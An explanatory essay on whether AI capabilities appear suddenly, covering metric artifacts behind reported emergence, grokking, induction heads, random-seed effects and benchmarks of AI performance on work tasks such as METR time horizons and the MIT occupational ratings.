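*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of tasks on which small models did no better than chance and large ones did much better. One was a set of arithmetic problems, such as adding three-digit numbers. In the GPT-3 family, scores stayed close to zero while training computation grew by several factors of ten, then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. In Google's LaMDA family, they rose at 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer scored no better than chance, while models with 70 to 280 billion did far better.

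Results on the Word in Context benchmark show how badly extrapolation could fail. The benchmark tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest version of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that the network's design might be to blame. Google later trained PaLM, which had the same general design, and the version with 540 billion parameters did better than chance.

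Wei and colleagues cautioned that the model size at which an ability appears is not fixed, since better data or training could bring it out in smaller models. They also suspected that strict marking caused some of the jumps.

### How a scoring rule can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) turned that suspicion into a theory in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* Suppose an answer is 40 tokens (pieces of text) long and earns credit only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and mistakes are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁴⁰.

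| Accuracy per token | Expected mistakes in 40 tokens | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 | 0.01% |
| 90% | 4 | 1.5% |
| 95% | 2 | 13% |
| 99% | 0.4 | 67% |
| 99.9% | 0.04 | 96% |

If an answer counts as correct only when all 40 of its tokens are correct, and mistakes are independent, small changes in per-token accuracy can have very different effects on a test score. Raising accuracy from 80% to 90% halves the number of mistakes, but the score on a 100-question test only rises from about 0 to 1. Raising it from 90% to 99% increases the score from about 1 to 67. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that mistakes are not really independent, but this calculation reproduces the shape of the published curves.

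Gaps in size between models make the rise look even steeper. The four GPT-3 models open to outside researchers had 0.35, 1.3, 6.7 and 175 billion parameters. Even if accuracy climbed steadily over the 26-fold gap between the last two, a graph of the four would show a sudden jump.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the theory on those models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with size. When they kept the strict marking but added many more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. They then examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests that was the source of many of the reported jumps. Over 92% of those jumps appeared under one of two scoring rules, exact match or multiple choice.

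Multiple-choice marking gives a full point if the model assigns its highest probability to the right option, and nothing otherwise. If a model raises that probability from 24% to 28% while the best wrong option stays at 26%, its score on the question goes from 0 to 1. LaMDA had shown jumps on some tasks under this rule, but they disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues used the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer. They also created jumps deliberately, by training networks of increasing size to reproduce photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but when the researchers instead counted the photographs whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the ability to reproduce images seemed to appear suddenly.

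Rylan Schaeffer told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that there was no evidence that "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts" in larger models. The paper makes a weaker claim, that some of the reported abilities are mirages, and does not rule out that others are real.

Strict marking is also often appropriate. A 40-token computer command with one wrong token may do nothing, or delete the wrong file, so the rise from 1.5% to 67% is a real change for anyone who wants to use the model. The mirage argument is stronger against the claim that such changes are unpredictable. If accuracy per token rises smoothly, a developer can estimate when whole answers will become reliable, but only if they know which finer measure to track. Wei and colleagues had found that small models were already assigning more probability to the right answers on six BIG-Bench tasks where their scores remained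 flat, but this did not reveal the model size at which scores would rise sharply.

### Jumps that remain under finer measures

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking whether a reported jump survives changes to the measure, the subset of questions and the prompt, and whether researchers can find a mechanism behind it. Some jumps survive a change of measure. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports accuracy, the probability of the right answer and the Brier score for saved copies of models on MMLU and a similar Chinese benchmark. All three improved markedly only once the model's loss on ordinary text had fallen below a certain level, although LaMDA's jumps had disappeared under the Brier score. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports breaks at the same point in training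 in several continuous measures, including the length of the words the model produced.

Some tasks have a threshold for mathematical reasons. A transformer processes text through a series of layers, each working on the output of the one before. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer cannot solve at a given difficulty unless it has a minimum number of layers. This result doesn't show that such thresholds are common in practice, since leading models can have a hundred layers or more and few everyday tasks have a known minimum.

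In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude that the choice of measure explains some reported jumps in ability but not all. They consider it an open question which jumps reflect a real change in the model's internal mechanism. To answer it, researchers have to examine that mechanism directly, which they have so far done most thoroughly in very small networks.

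### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) described an abrupt improvement in a small network. They trained a transformer with about 400,000 parameters on half of the division table modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around after 96 as hours do on a clock, and tested it on the other half. Each number was represented by an arbitrary symbol, so the data didn't directly show that 5 comes after 4. Within 1,000 training steps, the network was nearly perfect on the half it had seen. Its accuracy on the other half barely improved until step 100,000, then became nearly perfect at around step 1,000,000. Power and colleagues called this delayed improvement grokking.

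Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens during the long wait before a network generalizes. Their network learned addition modulo 113 from 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. They found that the trained network turns each number into an angle, like the position of a hand on a 113-hour clock, and adds two numbers by rotating one angle by the other. It uses five of these clocks, with hands that move at different speeds, and chooses the answer that best fits all five. Removing these five components left the network no better than guessing, while removing everything else slightly improved its performance.

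Once they knew the mechanism, Nanda and colleagues could look for it in copies of the network saved earlier in training. The network first memorised the training pairs, then gradually built the clocks while still relying on the memorised answers. Weight decay, a part of the training procedure that constantly pushes parameters towards smaller values, finally removed those answers. Accuracy on new pairs jumped only during this last phase, when the clocks were already in place. An outside tester would therefore have seen a sudden improvement, even though the clocks had formed gradually.

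Findings about grokking may not apply to language models. Grokking depends on training for thousands of passes over a small table, which gives the network time to memorise everything, whereas a language model is trained on a vast amount of text and processes most of it only a few times. Barez and colleagues say nobody has shown that the numerical findings about grokking carry over to large-scale training. The hidden build-up before a sudden improvement may still occur without memorisation. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025), models that were trained on each example only once did poorly at first on both old and new problems. They gradually developed internal features that did not yet improve their answers, then suddenly mastered the whole task.

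### Induction heads

Language models go through at least one abrupt change during training, which involves parts of the transformer called attention heads. For each token, an attention head weights every earlier token by its apparent relevance, then brings forward a weighted mixture of the information stored at those positions. For example, one head might give a verb's subject the most weight when processing the verb, while another might always favor the immediately preceding token. Each layer contains several heads that work in parallel.

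Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated sequences. If A was followed by B earlier in the text, and A appears again, an induction head raises the probability of B. It relies on another head in an earlier layer, which marks each token with the identity of the token before it. The induction head then attends to a position marked with the current token and copies the token there. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, for example, a model with induction heads is much better at finishing the name "Dursleys" after its first appearance, but worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs", because "Mrs" had previously been followed by "Dursley".

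Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning, which is how much a model learns from the text in front of it, by comparing the model's loss on the 50th and 500th tokens of a passage. Early in training the difference was below 0.15, so the model gave the later token at most about 1.16 times as much probability as the earlier one, on average. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, the difference rose to about 0.4, or 1.5 times as much probability, and then stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same window, which covered only 1–2% of the large models' training.

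This jump cannot come from all-or-nothing scoring, because loss is a continuous measure. It was even visible as a small bump in the overall loss curve, which averages over everything the model predicts.

The evidence that induction heads cause the improvement is strong for small models. One-layer networks, which have no second layer in which to combine two heads, never showed the jump. When Olsson and colleagues changed the design so that a single head could access the previous token directly, one-layer networks improved too, and deeper ones improved earlier. Deleting the induction heads from small models removed much of their in-context learning. For large models, the evidence is only correlational and comes from about 15 copies of each model saved during training.

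The change may be abrupt because two heads are needed, and neither is much use for this purpose without the other. In a simplified example, a skill's strength is the product of two parts, full strength is 1, and both parts start at 0.01. Training strengthens each part in proportion to how much this would reduce the error, which depends on how strong the other part already is. The skill's strength is 0.0001 at the start, 0.04 after three units of time, 0.69 after five and 0.94 after six. Both parts grow continuously, but the skill is barely measurable for the first half of that time. Theorists have found similar plateaus and drops in simple networks with several layers, according to Barez and colleagues. Larger groups of heads can behave similarly. In the controlled setting of *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), loss suddenly fell to nearly zero as induction heads formed,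 although many heads had developed gradually and their contributions simply added up.

Some researchers think in-context learning accounts for most of the other reported jumps. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes Lu and colleagues, who attribute supposedly emergent abilities to in-context learning combined with memory and knowledge of language. But induction heads alone cannot explain the jumps between small and large models, because they form in models of every size with at least two layers. Olsson and colleagues also found that, by their measure, a small model ends up with about as much in-context learning as a much larger one.

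### Luck and the two clusters

A model starts with random parameters and gets its training examples in a random order. Companies and researchers usually train only one model of each size, so they cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of luck. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on addition from 200 different random starts at each size, and on counting from 250. They trained the addition models on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, so a model could succeed only by learning a method that also works for longer numbers.

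At many sizes, the results fell into two clusters, one for models that had learned the general method and one for those that had not. The most common result jumped at a certain size, but the share of models that reached at least 20% accuracy rose gradually.

Suppose that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of training runs succeed at five successive model sizes, and that each run scores either 0 or 100. A researcher who trains one model of each size may get 0, 0, 100, 100 and 100 and conclude that the ability emerges at the third size. Another may get 0, 0, 0, 100 and 100 and conclude that it emerges at the fourth. The average score over many runs rises by 20 points from each size to the next.

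The models still fell into two groups when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the largest loss on any token in the answer, so strict scoring did not cause the clusters. They also found a true minimum size. No one-layer model learned to add longer numbers, however wide it was, and highly successful runs first appeared at three layers. But most runs failed at that size, so a researcher with only one run per size would probably have put the threshold too high.

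Training a large language model from scratch 80 times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues took Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, and continued training on news text mixed with MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each proportion of MMLU questions. For the model with 0.5 billion parameters, most runs scored close to zero when MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture. At 10%, the runs split into one group near zero and another at or above 25%, the score for guessing among four options. Above 20%, all 80 runs scored around or above that level. The model with 1.5 billion parameters reached that level consistently at 10%. Across runs, loss on the MMLU questions also fell into separate clusters, whereas loss on the training data had a single smooth peak.

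Models that scored near zero did worse than guessing because they did not produce a valid choice at all. Much of the split was therefore between models that had relearned how to answer a multiple-choice question, a modest ability, and models that had not. The shortcut also starts from a model that has already learned most of what it knows, so it shows how an ability can return after damage, which may differ from how it first develops.

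A test of grammar shows more clearly that a model can settle on one of two rules. To turn "The dog that can swim does bark" into a question, an English speaker moves "does" to the front. A model that simply moves the first auxiliary verb would produce "Can the dog that swim does bark?" The training questions fitted both rules, so the models were tested on sentences where the rules give different answers. With a training mixture that mostly favoured the correct rule, three-layer models applied neither rule consistently and scored around 70%. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0%. The larger models were more likely to follow one rule consistently, even if it was the wrong one.

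These experiments partly support both sides of the dispute. An individual model either learns a skill or fails to, as proponents of emergence claim, but the size at which models learn it depends partly on chance, and the odds of learning it change smoothly with size.

### Attention patterns as the missing piece

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for when skills appear during training. They studied Pythia, a family of language models whose developers saved copies throughout training, in five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten random starts for each. The skills were copying a string, repeating a word seen earlier, continuing a numbered list, and working out who receives something in a sentence about two people.

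In all four tasks, the probability of the correct next token stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next. The timing of this jump varied a great deal between random starts. Some of the smallest models never learned to copy a string, while all ten models at each of the two largest sizes did. Larger models also learned the skills earlier on average.

Baherwani and colleagues then compared the last copy without a skill to the first copy with it. Some attention heads had changed from spreading their attention almost evenly across tokens to concentrating it on exactly the right ones. To test whether this change was the cause, they ran the earlier copy with some of its heads forced to use the later copy's attention patterns. With up to 16 heads changed, the earlier copy recovered most of the missing ability, so it must already have contained nearly everything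 else it needed.

They had picked those heads because changing them helped most, and the two copies were close together in training, so the experiment doesn't show that the skill was latent in much earlier copies. It does show that those heads were the bottleneck. Further experiments on artificial tasks suggest why the heads learn suddenly. In one task, each output was 1 if an odd number of three particular inputs were 1, and the network had to discover which three of the 16 inputs mattered. Finding only two of the three doesn't help, because either answer is still equally likely without the third. The loss therefore stayed level for long stretches and dropped each time the network found a complete pattern. When each output depended on eight of the 16 inputs, the network made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, but with a built-in hint about where to look, it learned the task in under 1,000.

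### How many small jumps make a smooth curve

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose an explanation for why the overall loss curve is smooth if single skills appear so abruptly. They suggest that a model's knowledge consists of separate chunks, and that the model first learns the chunks most often needed to predict the training text.

For example, suppose that the second most common skill is needed a quarter as often as the most common one, the third a ninth as often, and the k-th 1/k² as often. Suppose also that a model learns each skill all at once, and that every use of a skill it lacks adds the same amount of error. After it has learned the n most common skills, the remaining error is proportional to the sum of 1/k² over all the others, which is close to 1/n. Learning ten times as many skills therefore cuts the error to about a tenth,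 which gives the kind of regular curve that developers observe. The error still falls in jumps, but they soon become too small to see, since the 11th skill removes about 9% of the remaining error, the 101st about 1% and the 1,001st about 0.1%.

Michaud and colleagues divided a language model's predictions into clusters that seem to rely on the same skill. They tentatively found that the frequencies of these clusters fell off at roughly the rate their theory requires. Baherwani and colleagues found that different examples of one task became solvable at different points in training, so even a test of a single skill averages over several jumps, which is a reason to expect even more smoothing.

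Averaging smooths the score only if the jumps come at different times and none is very large. Suppose a test covers 1,000 equally weighted skills and a model acquires each in a random month out of 100. The model acquires about ten skills a month, give or take three, and its score rises steadily by about one point a month. But if 300 of the skills depend on one missing component, the score jumps by up to 30 points when the model acquires it. Induction heads are the best-documented component of this kind, but they produced only a small bump in the loss.

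The ability to do a task can also appear abruptly if the task requires several skills at once. A model that has nine of the ten skills needed to run a laboratory experiment may still fail at every experiment. Schaeffer and colleagues consider this a plausible source of real emergence. But if different tasks require different combinations of skills, models learn to do them at different times, and average performance across tasks still improves smoothly.

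Loss is an average that weights each skill by how often ordinary text calls for it, not by how important it is. Olsson and colleagues point out that learning arithmetic would make only a microscopic difference to the loss curve. A model could become able to design a dangerous virus or check a proof without any visible change in its loss. So although a smooth loss curve is good evidence against a sudden improvement in everything at once, it is weak evidence against a sudden improvement in something important.

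General intelligence would appear abruptly in training if most abilities depended on the same missing component. These experiments don't rule this out, but none of them showed anything like it. The skills that appeared suddenly were narrow, such as modular arithmetic, copying and choosing a letter from a list. In-context learning is much broader, and many later abilities draw on it, but two-layer networks that acquired it were still poor at nearly everything else. In larger models, the loss kept falling smoothly for the remaining 98% of training, which suggests that they still had many separate things to learn.

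### From small models to the largest

The models in these experiments are tiny by current standards. GPT-3, from 2020, is more than 400 times the size of the largest Pythia model that Baherwani and colleagues studied, and they say their results may not extend to larger models or more sophisticated skills. The experiments also mainly cover learning to predict text or symbols. Models are later trained on problems with checkable answers, where they are rewarded for complete solutions. This could make learning more abrupt, because a model learns nothing from problems it never solves, but developers could make it less abrupt by supplying easier problems first.

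Larger models learned the same skills earlier and more reliably, so size seems to reduce the role of luck for any given skill. But larger models also start to learn harder skills, and luck may matter as much for those as it does when a small model learns to copy. Nobody can check this directly at the largest scale, because no company trains 80 copies of its best model from different random starts. When a new release can do something the previous one could not, outsiders cannot tell how much of the difference was due to chance.

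Researchers have had some success at predicting jumps. Barez and colleagues describe work by Snell and colleagues, who trained small models directly on a task, which makes the ability appear in weaker models than usual. By varying the amount of this extra training, they could extrapolate to the point at which the ability would appear without it. The method predicted whether models trained with up to four times as much computation would have the ability. That range is useful when a developer scales up in small steps, but it is far too small for an increase like the hundredfold one between GPT-2 and GPT-3. Signs inside the network might give earlier warning, but in nearly all the evidence for them, researchers studied the finished mechanism first and then looked for traces of it in copies of the model saved earlier in training.

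## Tests of AI on people's work tasks

Jobs involve much more than copying a string or adding two numbers. To find out whether AI systems also go quickly from failure to success on whole work tasks, researchers give them tasks of different lengths and record how often they succeed. They define a task's length as the time a person needs to do it, and plot the chance of success against that time. Success usually falls as tasks get longer, and the steepness of the fall determines how progress looks to the people who do the work.

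*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two patterns of AI progress by how steeply a system's success rate falls as tasks get longer. In a crashing wave, the rate falls steeply, so a system might complete nearly every one-hour task and almost no four-hour task. If its successor can handle tasks four times as long, nearly all four-hour tasks become achievable in one release, while success on ten-minute and hundred-hour tasks stays the same. In a rising tide, the rate falls gently, for example from 70% on ten-minute tasks to 55% on week-long ones. A better system then gains a few percentage points at every length, and no group of workers sees a sudden change. In Murray's *How will AI automation hit*, Matthias Mertens compares the two to standing on a beach, where a wave knocks a few people over, whereas a tide is "the water rising around everyone,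 step by step".

### Sixty thousand ratings by workers

Mertens and his colleagues at MIT started from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of 18,786 occupational tasks. They used GPT-4 to pick out the 11,768 on which a language model might cut a worker's time by at least 10%, and their results so far cover 6,648 of these. They used GPT-5 to turn each task into self-contained examples of about 150 words. The final set has 12,078 examples. Each went to five models from a pool of 41 released between June 2023 and August 2025, and answers could be no longer than 700 words.

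People with at least six months' experience in the occupation then rated the answers without being told that AI had written them. They scored each answer from 1 to 9 according to how a manager would view the work. Answers scoring 1 to 3 were not useful, and those scoring 4 to 6 needed editing. A 7, the pass mark, meant that the answer was just good enough to use as it stood, an 8 that it matched an average worker's, and a 9 that it was better than that. The researchers threw out about 43% of the ratings they first collected, mostly because of careless or contradictory responses, and replaced them. The final set contained 60,845 ratings.

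Across all models and tasks, 60% of the answers passed. About half scored at least 8, and 27% scored 9. The pass rate ranged from 49.8% for legal work to 69% for installation, maintenance and repair, where the test covered only the written part of the job.

Task length made little difference to whether models passed. In the MIT data, Mertens and colleagues found that the log-odds of passing, ln(p/(1 − p)) for a pass rate of p, fall by 0.27 each time a task takes ten times as long. A model that passes 60% of one-hour tasks would therefore pass 53.4% of ten-hour tasks. In 11 of the 22 job families, the researchers could not distinguish the drop from zero. The largest drop, for personal care and service, was 0.39.

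Newer models outperformed older ones by about the same amount at every task length. The slope was −0.27 for the leading models of 2023 and 2024, and −0.28 for those of 2025. By contrast, models with more than 100 billion parameters outperformed smaller ones mainly on short tasks. Their slope was −0.32, compared with −0.23 for the smaller models.

### How ten points become a doubling every three months

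Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' pass rate on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from 60% to just over 70%. Mertens and colleagues also report that the length of task the models could do at a given pass rate doubled every 2.7 months. This is the same finding, converted using the slope of pass rate against task length, though it sounds much more dramatic.

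1. The log-odds of a 60% chance are 0.405 and those of a 70% chance are 0.847, so the models gained 0.442.
2. Making a task ten times as long costs 0.27. The gain therefore covers 0.442/0.27 = 1.64 tenfold increases in length, which is a factor of 10^1.64, or about 43.
3. Reaching a factor of 43 takes 5.4 doublings. Spread over 15 months, that is one doubling every 2.8 months, close to the published figure.

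By this estimate, the best models of 2025 did as well on 65-hour tasks as the best models of 2024 did on 1.5-hour tasks. But the 2024 models would already have passed about 49% of 65-hour tasks. Because the curve is so flat, a small rise in pass rates greatly increases the task length at which models reach any given rate. If the slope had been −1.08, the same ten-point gain would have increased that length only 2.6 times, with a doubling every 11 months.

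For this reason, Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure speed by the change in the pass rate. The failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years, depending on task length. If that continues, models will pass 88–97% of the time on most of these tasks by 2030. The researchers call this an upper bound, because companies may not be able to keep increasing computing power as fast as they have. They also expect near-perfect performance to take several years longer.

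### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizons come from the same kind of curve, but METR fits a separate one to each AI system. The test it used until mid-2026 had 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks, and METR defines each task's length as the geometric mean of the times of their successful attempts. An AI agent (a model with tools for running programs and editing files) attempts every task six times, and software scores the results. The system's time horizon is the task length at which its fitted curve crosses 50%.

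A two-hour horizon therefore measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human times come from people who are new to the project, and someone who knew the code would often need less time.

The horizon is about four minutes for GPT-4 (2023), about an hour for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025) and more than five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 (late 2025). According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the longest horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. The doubling time was 131 days for the trend starting in 2023 and 89 days for the trend starting in 2024. On METR's older set of tasks, those two trends gave 165 and 109 days, so part of the apparent speed comes from the choice of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty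 and colleagues, 2026) gives the most recent estimate, a doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

The doubling time is more reliable than any single horizon. In ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), it changed by less than 10% under every way of treating the human times that was tested. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's speeds would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The data are weakest for long tasks. In its January 2026 set, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest.

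Doublings of the time horizon may not represent equal gains in ability either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes people. They found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises fairly regularly outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model whose horizon passed through the 2-to-30-minute range could appear to leap ahead on METR's chart after only a modest improvement.

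### How steep METR's curve is

METR also publishes the task length at which a system succeeds 80% of the time, and the two horizons together determine the slope. *tdko's Shortform* (2025) gives the horizons for GPT-5, from August 2025, as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. The first is 5.5 times the second, which is 0.74 of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale. The log-odds of success fall from 1.39 to 0 over that distance, so the slope is −1.39/0.74, or about −1.9. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives METR's horizons for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, as 14 hours and 1 hour, which makes the slope about −1.2.

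The table shows a system's chance of success on tasks longer and shorter than one it completes half the time. The last column shows how long it would take for the success rate on a task of fixed length to rise from 20% to 80%, using a doubling time of 2.7 months for the MIT data and 3.6 months for METR's.

| Data | Slope | A tenth as long | Ten times as long | A hundred times as long | From 20% to 80% |
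|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mertens and colleagues, all models | −0.27 | 57% | 43% | 37% | 7.7 years |
| METR, Claude Opus 4.6 | −1.2 | 77% | 23% | 8% | 2.3 years |
| METR, GPT-5 | −1.9 | 87% | 13% | 2% | 1.5 years |

METR's curves are four to seven times as steep as MIT's. Mertens and colleagues calculated a slope of −1.08 from METR's earlier data, perhaps a little flatter because combining systems of very different ability smooths out the fall in success. The difference is large either way, but it is easy to miss because the doubling times are similar. A doubling raises the odds of success much more when the curve is steep.

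Even so, at the current pace in METR's data, AI takes one and a half to two and a half years to go from failing at most tasks of a given length to succeeding at most of them. That is a short time for someone planning a career, but much slower than the overnight arrival of general intelligence that some people expect. Single tasks can change faster than the average, so a programmer whose job consisted of one task might see AI go from useless to reliable with a single release. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

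### Why the two curves differ

The subject of the work seems to matter less to this gap than how the researchers set up the tasks and judged the answers. METR tests software work, where a small mistake can ruin the whole task, but the MIT survey covers computer and mathematical occupations too, and the slope there was −0.29, hardly steeper than the overall figure. The mix of task lengths doesn't explain the gap either. METR's tasks include some that take only seconds, but when Mertens and colleagues left out the shortest ones, the slope changed only from −1.08 to −0.99.

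METR chooses long tasks that can't be split into independent pieces, typically ones like debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals a new problem. If every hour of such work carries a 10% risk of a mistake that ruins the task, the chance of finishing is 90% for a one-hour task, 43% for an eight-hour task and 1.5% for a forty-hour task. Mistakes do less damage in much office work, where a weak paragraph early in a report doesn't spoil the later pages. Mertens and colleagues interpret their curve with a model in which the slope depends on how quickly the number of connected steps grows with the length of the task.

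The MIT format may also have removed some of what makes long tasks hard. Someone who spends twenty hours on a report might spend most of them finding documents, asking colleagues and working out what the client wants. Once a 150-word description has supplied the facts, the model only has to write a page or two, even though the worker still records twenty hours for the task. The 700-word limit may also have made long tasks easier, although it probably constrained few answers, since 84% were shorter than 600 words.

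Workers in the survey estimated how long each task would take, usually after reading the AI's answers, while METR timed people on most of its tasks. Random errors in task lengths make any curve look flatter. Mertens and colleagues calculate that the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to turn a slope of −1.08 into −0.27, which they consider implausible. Random errors could still account for part of the difference.

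The difference in scoring is harder to dismiss. METR's software usually runs the finished program and checks that it works, whereas a rater reads an answer and decides whether a manager would accept it, and some bad answers look good. Suppose that raters pass 80% of the good answers and 40% of the bad ones. If the true success rate fell from 90% on short tasks to 10% on long ones, the pass rate would fall only from 76% to 44%. Mertens and colleagues doubt that such noise affects their estimates much, but they had no independent check on whether the answers would have worked in practice. Automatic scoring also misses whatever the software doesn't test, and METR found that agents did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole.

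Finally, the MIT data end with models from August 2025, each answering in a single turn without opening files, running programs or asking questions. Agents in 2026 do all of these things. The limit that Mertens and colleagues derived from the pace of 2024 and 2025 could be too low if progress has since sped up. Their flat curve is good evidence about written answers to clear requests. METR's steeper curve is a better guide to work that takes days and in which each step depends on the last, which is the kind of work an AI system would have to do to replace an employee.

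### Whole projects and real workplaces

Freelance projects combine many connected steps. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) tests AI agents on real projects that clients had paid freelancers to complete. An agent's score is the share of projects on which human evaluators consider its work at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at launch scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% at a high-effort setting, while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

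The best result rose by 3.3 in log-odds over thirteen months, compared with 0.44 over fifteen months for the MIT tasks. This looks much more like a wave than a tide. Much of the steepness could come from judging whole projects, just as strict marking made skills seem to emerge suddenly in language models. If every project had ten independent parts and all of them had to be acceptable, raising the success rate on each part from 69% to 92% would raise the score from 2.5% to about 41%. But clients buy whole projects, so the effect on freelancers could be as abrupt as the rise in the score. The jump from 21% to 41% between models available in the same autumn also shows how much the timing of a "sudden" change can depend on which model a client uses.

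In a test closer to employment, Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own research work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that no model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. Staff graded the results by hand against that standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points higher. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stop at their first attempt and miss the most important findings, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

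All six models score zero when judged by whether they can replace an employee, so this measure shows none of the year's progress. The average grades show that the models already do much of the work acceptably. If the remaining faults disappeared over the next few releases, the number of tasks done to an employee's standard could go from none to most of them while the grades rose by only twenty or thirty points. But the faults that Hong lists all concern judgement, and there are signs that judgement improves more slowly than skills with checkable answers.

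In its November 2026 tests, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Training on problems with checkable answers helps less with judgement, because it may take months to find out whether, for example, a research direction was a good choice.

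The gap between tidy tests and messy work may be wide. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with internal OpenAI and Google data on the length of task that their AI systems complete 80% of the time. Estimates that translate benchmark scores into METR horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Those estimates are extrapolations, so translation error could explain part of the gap. If the rest is real, a model with a METR horizon of a week could still need supervision several times a day when a company uses it.

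### Composite capability indices

Every one of these tests covers limited kinds of work, and strong models soon approach the top of the scale. Researchers who want to follow progress over many years therefore combine benchmarks into an index. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combined 37 benchmarks in Todd's account, uses a method from educational testing called item response theory. It gives each model an ability a, and each benchmark a difficulty d and a sharpness s, and predicts the model's score as

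score = 1/(1 + e^(−s(a − d)))

A computer then searches for the abilities, difficulties and sharpnesses that best reproduce all the known scores at once. For example, if two benchmarks have difficulties of 100 and 120 and both have a sharpness of 0.1, a model with an ability of 110 should score 73% on the easier one and 27% on the harder one. A model with an ability of 130 should score 95% and 73%. The stronger model's score on the easier benchmark is close to the maximum, so the estimate of its ability depends mostly on the harder one. The method can also compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests they did take.

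The zero point and unit size of an index are arbitrary, so its makers set them by assigning fixed values to certain models. Nguyen and Fithian point out that an index can draw on many benchmarks, but its points have no everyday meaning, unlike METR's hours. Equal steps on an index also may not be equal gains in ability. Other scales of intelligence share this weakness, and Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* that benchmark scores do too. A straight line or a kink on an index therefore shows progress only relative to the index's formula.

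### Whether Claude Mythos Preview was a jump

The best recent candidate for a sudden jump among leading models is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026, two months after releasing Claude Opus 4.6. According to Todd, Mythos represented about six months of progress in two on Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index. Anthropic estimated that progress was 1.9 times as fast as before if the new trend line started from Opus 4.5, and 4.3 times as fast if it started from Opus 4.6. The data can't establish a new rate, because moving the start by one model more than doubles the estimate.

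By AI Impacts' measure of discontinuities, Mythos was about four months ahead of the previous trend, while the 2008 jump in chess programs equaled four years of progress on a much slower trend.

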